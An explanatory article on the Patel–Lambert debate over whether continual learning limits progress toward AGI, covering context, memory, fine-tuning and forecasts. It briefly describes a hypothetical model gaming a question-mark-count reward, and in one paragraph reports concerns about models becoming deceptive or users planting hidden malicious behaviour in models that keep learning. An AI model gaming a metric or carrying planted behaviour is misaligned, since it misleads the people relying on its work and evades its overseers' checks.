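# Nathan Lambert and Dwarkesh Patel on continual learning as a bottleneck to AGI

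## How a language model can learn after it is released

Continual learning is the ability of an AI system to improve from experience after its release and keep those improvements. People do this without much thought. A new employee makes mistakes in the first week, hears about them, and works differently by the sixth month. The language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar products do much less of it. A user can spend an afternoon explaining how she likes things done, and the next day she has to explain it again unless extra software has kept a note. Since 2025, people in and around the AI industry have argued about how much this limitation matters, and especially about whether it will delay artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI with the breadth of human ability.

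Dwarkesh Patel brought the argument to a wide audience. He hosts a podcast of long interviews with leading AI thinkers, and he writes about the models from his experience of trying hard to get work out of them. In his essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) site, he says he is not an AI researcher. Nathan Lambert is an AI researcher who works on post-training, the later stages of training that turn a raw text predictor into a useful assistant, and he writes the newsletter Interconnects. When he answered Patel, he was at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit lab he had joined in October 2023 (Interconnects, *Farewell Ai2*). He now heads Trillium Labs, his new post-training nonprofit (Lambert, 2026, *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*).

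The exchange began on 2 June 2025, when Patel (2025) described AI tools that did not improve with practice in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. Lambert replied in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, which the podcast feed of his newsletter, *Interconnects*, dates to 15 August 2025. He proposed, roughly, giving the models the full context of the job. Patel returned to the subject on 2 December 2025 in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. In June 2026 he asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast site whether six months of work experience might fit into a model's input, and on 7 August 2026 he published *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*.

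*Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 explainer from Transformer, reports that OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever agreed with Patel that the gap is a major obstacle, while Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said his company had some evidence that the problem was easier than it looks.

### What training does, and why it stops

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, and in this way an answer grows one piece at a time. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the size of modern models at billions to trillions of parameters. These are mostly weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one part of the network influences another. In shorthand, the model computes

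p(next token | text so far; w)

where w stands for all the weights together. Only two things in that expression can change after release, the text and w, and every technique for teaching a released model works on one or the other.

Training sets the weights, w, which start out random. The developer's software runs the model on a passage, compares its prediction with the token that came next, and shifts each weight slightly to make the right token more probable. After an enormous number of these steps, the developer trains the model further, using examples of good answers and rewards for good results. Then the developer releases the model, and the weights normally stay fixed, even when a user tells the chatbot that it did well.

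Developers have good reasons to keep a model's weights fixed after release. If every user's feedback changed the weights, according to Transformer, malicious users could easily teach the model to be racist, and well-meaning ones could gradually undo its original training. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos that if a model keeps learning after release, the safety tests its developer ran beforehand may no longer be valid. One shared set of weights is also cheaper to run than a separate set for each person, because it can serve thousands of people at once.

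### One correction, four ways to keep it

Suppose an editor is revising a newsletter with a model's help, and the draft opens with "But what does this mean for renters?" She replaces the line with a plain statement and tells the model that she dislikes rhetorical questions.

This usually works for the rest of the session. Her remark is now part of the text so far, so it shifts the probabilities of everything that follows, and the next paragraphs come without rhetorical questions. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model adapts to information in its context window, which is the text and other input it can take into account at once, while w does not change. The context holds her exact wording and both the old and new openings until the session ends, when all of it is lost. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares the result to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form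 new memories, because the model has no way to move what it picks up in context into its weights.

She could try never closing the session. The largest context windows hold about two million tokens, or some 25 novels. That is plenty for a newsletter but perhaps not for years of newsletters and the related email. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) object in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* that very long contexts waste computation and that models perform worse as the context grows. The research group Epoch AI is more hopeful because context lengths have been growing about thirtyfold a year, but it also expects long contexts to be prohibitively slow or expensive without much more hardware and better algorithms.

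The usual remedy for a session that has grown too long is compaction, in which the software has the model write a short summary, discards the rest, and continues from the summary. This takes little computation, and the editor's rule will probably survive as a line such as "avoid rhetorical questions," but her reasons may be lost. Suppose she had explained that such questions sound to her like advertising, and had let one stand because a reader had really asked it. Without those details, the model may well cut the next reader's question from the draft. Patel had a similar experience with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which would undo a hard-won improvement after compaction because the summary had left out the reason for it. Whoever writes the summary, whether a person or a model, has to decide what matters before knowing what the next task will be. Compaction also only extends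 the current session, so a new one still starts from nothing.

Carrying the correction into next week's session requires a memory system, software that saves notes or past conversations in a separate database and puts the relevant ones back into the context window. Only this route lets the editor open the list of notes and fix or delete one. But a short note has the same gaps as a summary, and a complete archive is useful only if the search finds the right page. If she asks for "a punchier opening," the software has to fetch a note about rhetorical questions even though her request contains neither word. One sign that a system has truly absorbed a fact is that it recalls the fact even when it is only implicitly relevant, according to *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, which introduces a test called ImprintBench. Dorovatas and colleagues add that such a store either grows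 without limit or compresses its contents so much that it risks losing something critical. Anything the software retrieves also takes up room in the window each time.

Fine-tuning is the only one of the four that changes w. The developer, or an automated process, collects drafts from before and after the editor's corrections and trains the model further to make the corrected versions more probable. A variant called context distillation starts from the note. The model writes with the note in its window, and training adjusts the weights until it writes the same way without the note. Afterwards, the model can follow the preference without searching for a note or using space in its window. Fine-tuning might also capture preferences that the editor never stated and that show only in her edits. However, she can't remove her dislike of rhetorical questions by deleting a line, as she could with a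 list of notes, because no single weight stores it.

The computing resources needed depend on how much of the model changes. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. Each of these adapters takes about as much storage as a short phone video, according to Transformer. LoRA suits small adjustments better than large new skills. Training a full private copy of the weights for each user is much less efficient. In his Dwarkesh Podcast piece of August 2026, Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3, from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, uses its hardware efficiently only when it generates more than 2,400 pieces of text at once. A big company can keep its own copy that busy, but Patel thinks a single editor might get a hundredth of the efficiency or less.

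### Why one remark makes a poor training set

Fine-tuning a model on new material can also weaken its earlier abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. After training on a few hundred of the editor's corrected drafts, the model might avoid rhetorical questions perfectly but become worse at writing interview questions, or at French. This happens because the model uses the same weights for many tasks, so a change that improves one can harm another.

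A human assistant would need to hear the complaint only once, and could probably guess that the editor won't like openings such as "Picture this" either. Sample efficiency means how much a learner improves from a given amount of data. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented under Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay, names two things at which current AIs are worse than people when they learn from feedback on their own work: sample efficiency and judging reliably whether they have done well. For a model, the effect of feedback depends on how it is given. One sentence from the editor is enough to change the next draft if it is in the context window, but is close to useless as training data. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes the same problem with attempts to update weights during use, which mostly either end in catastrophic forgetting or have so little useful data that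 only very small updates are possible.

Developers compensate for poor sample efficiency by giving models more practice, most successfully through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that Lambert and his colleagues coined in their 2024 paper on the Tülu 3 models. The developer sets the model tasks whose results a program can check, has it make many attempts, and adjusts its weights so that whatever led to correct results becomes more likely. This works well for mathematics with known answers and for code that has to pass tests. It is poorly suited to teaching the editor's taste, because only she can judge whether a paragraph reads better, and she won't grade ten thousand attempts. A program could count question marks instead, and training the model to lower that count would soon produce drafts with none. But the model could get there by cutting questions that readers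 had sent in, or by ending "Who wouldn't want that" with a period.

### How the research problem has changed

For decades, researchers on continual learning worked mainly on forgetting. Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, a post of 29 May, argues that in retrospect the field was working on the wrong problems. Researchers typically trained small networks, sometimes only a few layers deep, on one task after another. Training on each new task ruined performance on the previous ones, so researchers mixed stored examples of old tasks into the new training, or limited changes to the weights most important for old tasks. Later work suggested that the networks had lost less than their scores indicated. Much of what a network had learned about an earlier task remained in its inner layers, and retraining the output layers restored the ability fairly easily.

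Networks have since grown, and Lampinen claims that forgetting has become a smaller problem, though not that it has gone away. Developers now train a large model in several stages on very different material, which Lampinen points out would fail if each stage wiped out the one before. Bigger models have more capacity, and in wider ones the adjustments for different tasks interfere with each other less. Models that have already trained on a lot of text also forget less than models starting from scratch. A few months earlier, Transformer had said nearly the opposite, that forgetting is as inevitable as ever in modern models and that larger ones may even suffer more. Lampinen has the stronger case when it comes to developers' own training, since the multi-stage procedure works. But developers mix old material into a planned training stage and people check the results, while an update made from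 one editor's afternoon of work has neither safeguard.

Lampinen thinks current models are worst at building on what they have learned. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster, and may understand the old ones better as a result. Similarly, after a year of corrections, the editor would want her model to need less explanation for each new one. Her complaint about teaser headlines should also help it infer that she objected to rhetorical questions because they withhold information. Lampinen knows of no general method for achieving this. It may be enough to combine existing methods in a system that writes notes, retrieves them and occasionally trains them into the weights, in which case the main obstacles are expense and engineering. Dorovatas and colleagues propose a similar design. Alternatively, the hard boundary between context and weights may be the problem,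 since brains have no such boundary and learn on every timescale from milliseconds to a lifetime.

The meaning of "continual learning" has broadened along with the problem. Lambert would accept any system that has the right effect, including one that relies on notes and retrieval. Patel now uses the term to mean updates to the model's weights. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) criticize the field for mostly treating continual learning as managing context and preventing forgetting, when the goal is for a model to become more competent as the world changes.

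### A bottleneck on what

The subtitle of Patel's first essay calls continual learning a huge bottleneck. This could be a claim about research, jobs or the definition of AGI, and someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others.

As a claim about research, the bottleneck claim means that AI progress will slow down until somebody solves continual learning. Lambert argues against this version, and Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, also starts from it in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. It is the easiest of the three to doubt, because a developer can train a better model next year even if this year's model learned nothing from its users. Lampinen considers continual learning important but says it is not obviously necessary for any particular goal, since a language model can reach new insights in an area of mathematics even if a mathematician may learn that area more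 efficiently.

The claim about jobs is that an AI without continual learning can do many of the tasks in a job and still not fill the position. The editor's model may draft well every day and never learn what she wants, as a colleague would. Patel defends this claim in his Dwarkesh Podcast piece of August 2026, where he doubts that AIs can do whole jobs as competently as people if they carry only written notes from one session to the next. The claim also drives his forecasts for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the largest past technologies did. Either the claim about jobs or the one about research could easily be true without the other. Greenblatt, for example, expects AI to fully automate AI research before it matches the best human sample efficiency at learning on the job.

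Whether a system without continual learning counts as AGI depends largely on how one defines the term. Lambert says in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that we already have AGI, so by his definition a lack of continual learning cannot block it. Patel reserves the term for systems that can do whole jobs as people do, so by his definition AGI requires continual learning if those jobs do. They could agree on everything the editor's model can and cannot do and still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

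## Patel's case: podcast tools that do not improve with practice

Patel wrote his June 2025 essay partly in response to Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic. Bricken had told him on his podcast that even if AI progress stopped completely, companies should be able to automate white-collar work within five years, because collecting data on each kind of task is easy enough. Patel disagreed. He wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that large companies had not rebuilt their work around language models because it was hard to get ordinary human-like labor out of the models, not because managers were stodgy. He had spent a lot of time trying to do so himself.

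### A hundred hours of building tools

Patel estimated that he had spent more than a hundred hours on small tools for the podcast's post-production. He wanted models to rewrite automatically generated transcripts so that they read well, and to find passages worth posting as clips. He also had them write essays with him, one passage at a time. These tasks should suit a language model, since each is short and self-contained, and both the input and output are text. He rated the results 5 out of 10, which he called impressive.

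Patel complained that the models' score never rose with practice. A new human editor might also start at five, but Patel's editors noticed small things, thought about what the audience responded to, and became extremely good. He could keep rewording a model's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation, but in his experience the model never improved the way an employee does. He still hired a person to clean up transcripts, though Claude 4 Opus could technically do it.

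Patel did see models learn within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its first four paragraphs or so were bad, and he rewrote them. After that its suggestions became good, but only until the session ended. Compaction, which replaces earlier conversation with a summary, would extend the session, but he expected summaries to be brittle outside software engineering, a field where most of what matters is already text. Reinforcement learning needs practice tasks, but none of his human editors had needed a purpose-built training environment for each part of the job. He could imagine a smarter model that took a vague complaint, invented its own exercises and trained on them, but he thought this sounded really hard and doubted it would work for many kinds of feedback.

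Patel concluded that if progress stopped in June 2025, AI would take over many tasks, but less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. The figure is a guess, and nobody can check it because progress did not stop.

### The saxophone

Patel compares teaching a model through prompts to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Patel imagines a school where each student gets a single attempt. At her first mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. No student learns to play this way, however good the notes become. Patel used the analogy again in August 2026.

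The saxophone analogy works for saxophones because much of playing one is control of the lips, breath and fingers, which nobody can pass on in writing. But Patel's tasks consist of text, so a model can see an example of the work, such as a raw transcript next to the finished version, as well as a description of it. The student in the analogy is also a beginner, while the model already writes fluently. A closer comparison might be a professional saxophonist who sits in with a band for one night, with a page of notes and some recordings of earlier shows. She would get through the set, though she wouldn't play as well as a regular member.

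Patel's experience with essays supports this, since the model's suggestions became good after he rewrote only a few paragraphs. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz asks why Patel couldn't begin every session with a curated set of such rewrites. Mowshowitz also points out that a model's user can do things no music teacher can, such as give the student new tools or send in the same student in the same mental state as many times as necessary. If Claude Code keeps undoing an optimization, a programmer can explain the optimization in a code comment. Lambert similarly replies that the models should get the full context of the job.

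Part of the analogy still holds. After six months, an editor may know which tangents the audience will sit through without being able to explain how she knows. Her finished episodes reflect that judgment, but only an experiment can show whether a model could work it out from them.

### Does the trouble go beyond one podcast?

The commentator Matt Reardon accused Patel of the common error of thinking that the work closest to you is unusually hard to automate. Mowshowitz partly agreed. He considers Patel a 99th-percentile performer whose work is probably harder to automate than most office work, much of which does not depend on what a worker has absorbed over the years. Herbie Bradley replied to Reardon that most researchers he knew saw continual learning as a big problem to solve before AGI.

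Mowshowitz also thinks a hundred hours is very little. With help from Claude, he estimates that people spend an hour learning for every two hours they work, slightly less than half of it on the job. American doctors spend four years in medical school and about four more in residency before they practice. If a company put comparable effort into one specialized model, the model might score well above 5 out of 10.

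Patel gave his best answer to this six months later, in a December 2025 essay. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel agrees that they could, but the model would have to learn how macrophages look on slides prepared by this particular lab, and then somebody would have to build another training pipeline for the lab's next small task. A person learns such things without anyone setting up a project. Patel's argument is about the work needed to train a model for each task, and it applies to far more jobs than the saxophone story does. It also gets weaker as AI systems become able to build the pipelines themselves.

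Patel's tools have changed since 2025. In a paid sponsor message accompanying *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that his team uses Grok Bot as a producer. When an editor posts a rough cut, the software matches Patel's notes to the right moments in the transcript, suggests edits using a file of his preferences, and sends him its top candidates for clips. An advertisement is poor evidence of quality, and Patel still reviews the results and employs editors. But picking clips was one of his original tasks, and the tool apparently handles it with the kind of written notes that he had expected to fall short.

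### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of the essay. His median date for things "going crazy" was also roughly 2032, and he doubted that AI would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress. He disagreed with the claim that reinforcement learning is unlike human learning. His best guess was that people at work mostly notice when something went well or badly, either from a colleague or by looking at the result, and then adjust. A developer could train an AI on the same signals. Greenblatt considered the models' weaknesses in self-checking and sample efficiency differences of degree, and said AIs were improving at both.

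If he is right, nobody has to discover a new kind of learning, and the gap can close gradually. He thought that simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would probably fix Patel's podcast tools, and that an AI might even run the training itself. Companies just hadn't turned this into an easy feature. Patel had treated written instructions as the only way for users to teach a model, so his hundred hours of work on the tools aren't evidence against fine-tuning. Still, a difference of degree can be large enough to matter, and a small podcast produces few corrections to train on.

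Greenblatt also thought that something other than a lack of learning on the job was holding AI back in most useful work. In mid-2025, AI agents did worse at software engineering than people who had three hours for the task, and he thought this was because the models were bad agents or confused. People can learn little on the job in three hours, so a lack of such learning probably explains little of that gap. He accepted that it might well be the limit for podcast work.

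### Even odds by 2028 and 2032

In June 2025, Patel gave dates for two milestones and said he would take an even bet on each. The earlier date was 2028, for an AI that can do his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent general manager could in a week. It would have to find receipts on different websites, email people for missing invoices, and file the form. This task depends more on computer use than on continual learning. Patel expected slow progress because an AI might work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, and because there is no store of recorded computer use comparable to the text on the internet. He thought computer use was at the stage language models had reached with GPT-2, four years before GPT-4. Mowshowitz was inclined to bet against him on both dates, and argued that most of a tax return consists of short steps that are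 easy to check.

Patel's later date, 2032, was for an AI that learns on the job as easily and quickly as a person does, in any white-collar work. His test case is an AI video editor that, after six months, understands Patel's preferences, the channel and the audience as deeply as a human would. He saw no obvious way to build this kind of learning into current models. But seven years is a long time in AI, since GPT-1 had only just come out seven years earlier.

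Patel also expected the chance of AGI in any given year to fall sharply after 2030. Developers had been increasing the computing power used to train the best models more than fourfold a year. At that rate, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years (4⁵ = 1,024), and Patel thought limits on chips, power and eventually the share of the economy that could go into training would stop the growth by the end of the decade. After that, progress would have to come mostly from better algorithms, and researchers would already have found the easy ones. If AGI had not arrived by then, the world might look fairly normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

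This is slightly inconsistent with the rest of the essay. If continual learning needs an idea nobody has had yet, an end to growth in computing power should matter less for it than for abilities that improve with scale alone. But more computing power does let researchers test more ideas. The forecast also assumes people will keep doing the research.

### Why teach a model Excel?

In December 2025, Patel added an argument based on how AI companies spend their money. They were paying a supply chain of firms to create practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argues that if models will soon learn on the job, this preparation is pointless, because they could pick up Excel when they needed to, and that if they won't, AGI is not imminent. He quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the billions of dollars spent on expert-written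 examples to the expert systems of an earlier era, when companies paid specialists to put their reasoning into programs.

The choice is less stark than Patel makes it. Developers replace their models often, so a company that expected models to start learning on the job in three years would still have good reason to teach this year's model Excel. Patel considers a related objection, that it is cheaper to teach a common skill once during training than separately for every customer. He accepts this for browsers and other standard tools, but argues persuasively that people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company. The spending mostly shows that AI companies did not expect human-like learners within the commercial life of the models they were training.

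Patel predicted that the labs would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, and that it would count as real progress. He thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years, which is consistent with his earlier date of 2032. He compared this to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated impressively in 2020 but developers were still improving. He expected significant progress on continual learning by 2030, and AI revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but not the automation of all knowledge work. He expected to say then that AGI needed something else as well.

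### Copies that pool what they learn

Patel was much more optimistic about the long run, for the same reason. A human editor's learning improves only her own work, but copies of a model could do different jobs across the economy and combine what they learned, so in effect one AI would be learning every job at once. Such a system might become superintelligent quite quickly even if researchers found no further algorithmic improvements. Patel calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion."

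Greenblatt found this reasonable but said it would go more slowly if efficient learning took a lot of computation. He estimated that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations in a lifetime, and that the largest training runs would soon use 10²⁷, more than 3,000 times as many. So an AI that learned as efficiently as the best humans, and needed no more computation than a brain to do it, would almost immediately become vastly superhuman. On this view, the stage at which an AI only matches a good employee at learning, as in Patel's 2032 forecast, might be very short, unless an AI needs far more computation than a person to learn the same thing.

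By December 2025, Patel expected the gains from pooling to level off. The first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a great deal, the next thousand less, and the millionth would probably see little that the others had missed. He also thought that competitors would soon copy whichever lab made the first breakthrough, so he did not expect that lab to get far ahead.

In his August 2026 predictions on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he gives the leading lab a better chance. The best model attracts the most demanding work and the most feedback, and once that feedback improves the model, the advantage of being ahead should grow. A lab that keeps its best model internal for four months, as he says Anthropic did with Mythos, would lose four months of learning from users. The two forecasts conflict to some extent, since a larger user base helps little if the millionth copy learns almost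 nothing new. But even without pooling what its copies learn, a leader could keep its customers because its model had spent months learning about their organizations, and switching would mean training a replacement from scratch.

Patel also thinks continual learning would undermine much of current AI safety practice. Like Yejin Choi, he doubts the value of checks before release once models keep changing, and many proposed regulations rely on such checks. He suggests monthly or quarterly inspections instead, and opposes fixing a regulatory regime now. A model could still change for weeks between inspections without anyone checking it. Most alignment techniques, which try to make an AI behave as its developers intend, are also designed for a fixed set of weights. Patel knows of little research on how to keep a model from becoming deceptive while its weights keep changing, or on how to stop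 users from planting hidden malicious behavior in a model that learns from everyone. He compares the problem to raising children, who will meet strange ideas after they leave home and need enough good sense to cope with them.

### Could AI researchers solve it first?

The most important objection to Patel's dates came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development. In a comment on the June 2025 essay, which Mowshowitz reprinted under Kokotajlo's name, he said his only serious disagreement with Patel was about continual learning. He gave it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. He expected superhuman AI programmers early that year, around when Patel expected AI to manage his taxes. These programmers would speed up research on algorithms, so an innovation that felt like it belonged in 2032 might come later in 2028. In *AI 2027*, developers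 start with a clumsy version of continual learning, fine-tuning the model every week and eventually every day, partly on data from its work. A more elegant method later replaces this.

In December 2025, Patel found it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's basic ability to learn would solve a problem that people had worked on for the better part of a century. A reader replied under his essay that automated researchers would only have to speed up ordinary research. If the problem would take 5 to 15 more years at the normal pace, good automated coding and help with experiments might reduce that to 1 to 3. The reader added that a large group of AI agents could find its own weaknesses, build training environments and retrain the shared model. Even if the group needed a thousand times as much data as a person, it could learn a new job faster, because tens of thousands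 of copies would be collecting the data. This would not work for everything, since a thousand copies could not each learn from a different war.

The forecasts of Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, have moved in both directions since then. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that his median for AI that a company would value more than all its human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. Such an AI would presumably pass Patel's video editor test, by whatever method. Their main evidence is an estimate by the independent evaluator METR that Anthropic is making progress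 about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. The group's own model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup this large by November.

Others find this too confident. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated Kokotajlo on the podcast, sees about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, and his median for full automation is 2040, according to Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

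Patel has largely come around to Kokotajlo's argument. On 13 November 2026, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and that by 2030 AI would at least match the best experts in every field. Progress in mathematics, including AI's solution of a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, strongly influenced his view. He thinks persistent trial and error can work in AI research too, because researchers can measure whether a change makes training more efficient. A model that learns poorly on the job might therefore still help to build one that learns well.

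Millidge's main scenario for a world without superintelligence in 2036 still includes a failure to solve continual learning. In that scenario, which he considers unlikely, AI also becomes very good at whatever people put into a benchmark but never generalizes well. Patel has not changed his mind about what the models are like to work with. On 24 November, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he said that current AI was worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor."

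## Lambert's reply: give the model the context of the job

Lambert does not dispute that Patel's podcast tools stay at 5 out of 10, but he thinks this matters little for the course of AI. *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* starts from the premise that present systems are already AGI and argues that continual learning is not a bottleneck to further progress. Lambert says that developers will get something indistinguishable from human learning "for free" if they simply keep scaling their systems.

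These are separate claims. The first could be true even if no model ever became a good podcast editor. The second is a prediction about what models will be able to do, and it is the one that would help Patel.

### Birds and airliners

Lambert's main complaint is that Patel wants language models to be more like people. Human intelligence inspired AI, he writes, but the industry has stopped copying it. It is trying to get from the Wright brothers' airplane to the Boeing 737 as fast as it can, not to build a bird. Lambert made a similar comparison with flight in June 2025, in his response to an Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*. He argued that failures on individual puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi, cannot prove that models don't reason. In August he applied the same idea to learning, arguing that language models reason and that systems built on them will learn continually, without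 doing either the way humans do.

The comparison with reasoning is a bit unfair to Patel. People who deny that models reason may object to how a model reaches a correct answer, whereas Patel objected to the results. After a hundred hours of his work, the tools were no better at the job. He would presumably have been happy with a fix that worked nothing like human learning.

Lambert says it is hard to get humanlike labor out of the models because the technology is still at an early stage. Human work takes a great deal of context and quick thinking, and he says developers are starting to get both from models. He also questions whether humanlike labor should be the goal, since people may want AI to augment human workers. He doesn't think a system has to replace a worker outright to count as AGI. That is a reasonable view about what to build, but it has no bearing on whether a model could do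 the editor's job if Patel wanted it to.

Because Lambert calls present systems AGI, he also has no AGI date to compare with Patel's 2032. He comes closest to a forecast when he says that ChatGPT's memory feature had become far better for him, and that with the more powerful models of the next 18 months this ability to pick up context would start to seem magical. Eighteen months from the post is mid-February 2027, but it would be hard to test whether the ability seems "magical" by then.

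Lambert doesn't rule out a deeper kind of continual learning. A week after Patel's essay, in *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, he described it as a low-probability algorithmic breakthrough. He also found the idea of a model that learns from its user close to dystopian, and thought it safer to frame the goal as personalization. By August he was saying that researchers would eventually solve it, but that the result would be a new type of AI, separate from the language models that companies are now improving. He called it the ultimate "nerd snipe," a problem so absorbing that researchers cannot leave it alone.

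### Chollet's question

Lambert also cites a question from François Chollet, the researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, which test how well an AI system handles unfamiliar tasks. At an ARC-AGI event, Chollet asked Patel how adapting to a new task differs from learning on the fly, since the two sounded the same to him. Lambert thinks the question exposes a weakness in Patel's argument, because language models already pick up subtle context very quickly and often infer things nobody told them.

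One difference is whether the adaptation lasts, and it didn't when Patel wrote essays with a model. But Chollet's question is still a good one if software can easily restore the adaptation, for instance by starting each session with Patel's earlier rewrites, as Mowshowitz suggested. Someone who saw only the drafts couldn't tell whether the model had retained anything or had just been shown the rewrites again. It is harder to know whether this would still work with years of rewrites to choose from.

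### A newsletter archive as context

A newsletter is a good case for trying Lambert's proposal because so much of the work is already text. One reader counted 356 issues of Lambert's own newsletter. If they average 1,500 words, which is a guess, the archive is about 700,000 tokens and would fit easily into the largest context windows.

But the published issues only show finished work. The editor who dislikes rhetorical questions would also want to collect her marked-up drafts, her comments to writers, letters from readers, and the number of people who opened each issue or unsubscribed after it. This could be several times the size of the archive, so the software would have to choose what to load.

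Suppose next week's issue is about rents. The software first loads a short file of the editor's standing preferences. Then it searches for earlier issues on housing, so the new one doesn't repeat or contradict them, and for a few before-and-after drafts of similar pieces. The model writes a draft with all this in its context window and checks it against the preference file. After the editor corrects the draft, the software stores both versions, and the model adds a note on what she changed and, if she gave a reason, why. The following week, the model has slightly more context to use. If the drafts get better over the months, this is continual learning in Lambert's sense, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

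How soon the notes fill the window depends on the job. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a hypothetical model with a window of a million tokens, a task that takes up about half of it, and about 1,000 tokens of new notes from each task. The other half of the window could hold notes from 500 tasks. Notes from a weekly newsletter would take more than nine years to fill that space. An assistant who answers fifty letters a day would fill it in ten working days if the notes from each letter were as long, and the software would then have to start searching or summarizing them.

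Some people already work roughly like this. *How I Run My Entire Newsletter Inside Claude Code* describes a five-layer setup that covers everything from researching topics to publishing. When asked which part made the most difference, the writer said it was the whole system. That fits Lambert's view that the software around a model matters a great deal, but one enthusiast's account can't show that the drafts improve from month to month.

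Better search would not help with information the archive never contained. The archive holds the stories the editor ran but few of the ideas she dropped, so the model has little evidence of what she leaves out. She may have held a piece back because a source sounded nervous on the phone. She may know that one reader complains about everything, while another writes only when something is badly wrong. The archive can also mislead the model. If she turned against rhetorical questions only this year, it still contains hundreds that she approved.

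She could fill some of these gaps by writing more down, and the software could prompt her to explain why she dropped a story. But both mean extra work for her, so Patel's complaint about custom training for every small task still applies in a milder form. A human assistant would pick up a lot of this just by sitting in the same room.

The archive also has a more basic limit. *Prosaic Continual Learning* says that notes can give a model the right information but can't make it more capable, and that real gains in capability have to wait for the next generation of models. This is less of a problem for Lambert because he expects the next generation to be better, and the editor can give it the same archive. The new model might find patterns that the old one missed.

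Lambert has been less confident, however, about progress in writing. In September 2025 he wrote that the quality of models' prose had leveled off, and in March 2026 he attributed this to a tension in people's preferences. If readers disagree about what good writing is, a developer has no single standard to train toward. Giving a model one editor's archive avoids much of this problem, because the drafts only have to please her. So extra context may be most useful for the work that scaling has improved least, which includes most of what Patel wanted from his tools.

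### Progress without a video editor

Models have become far more capable since August 2025 without learning on the job, so Lambert was right that developers did not need continual learning to keep making better models. Whether those models can do a whole job is still largely an open question. Patel says his complaint still holds, because even GPT-6 can't be his video editor.

Lambert's claim about context does address jobs, and his own experience gives it some support. In September 2025 he compared three coding tools that can all run the same model, Claude 4 Sonnet. He found GitHub Copilot "borderline drunk at the wheel" and Cursor smart but a little distracted, while Claude Code stayed on topic. Because the weights were the same, the differences had to come from the software that controls what the model sees and what it can do. This suggests that a poor setup can waste a good deal of a fixed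 model's ability.

Lambert's comparison of Claude Code with Copilot is weaker evidence for learning. It records one user's impressions of different tools, whereas Patel wants one tool that improves the longer he uses it. Claude Code did not become better than Copilot by working for Lambert for a month. In the same month, he described language models as still very flawed at understanding long contexts, and a 700,000-token newsletter archive is a very long context.

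His experience six months later was mixed. On 18 March 2026, Lambert reviewed GPT 5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and said that he never seemed to hit its context limit and that compaction had become less noticeable. But he found both GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 slightly forgetful. If he put several tasks in one message, they often dropped some, and sometimes they seemed to return to an earlier problem instead of the latest one. A model that does this might overlook the relevant note even with an editor's entire archive in its context.

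### Self-improvement with losses

Lambert thinks AI can advance without continual learning, but he doesn't believe in recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds still better AI even faster. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published on 22 March 2026, he says that this runaway process needs a closed loop, in which models can keep improving themselves. Each generation must also bring a bigger gain than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency as it goes. He expects friction to undermine all of these conditions. He thinks models will become central to AI development, but that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He still expects "socially destabilizing changes" within a few years.

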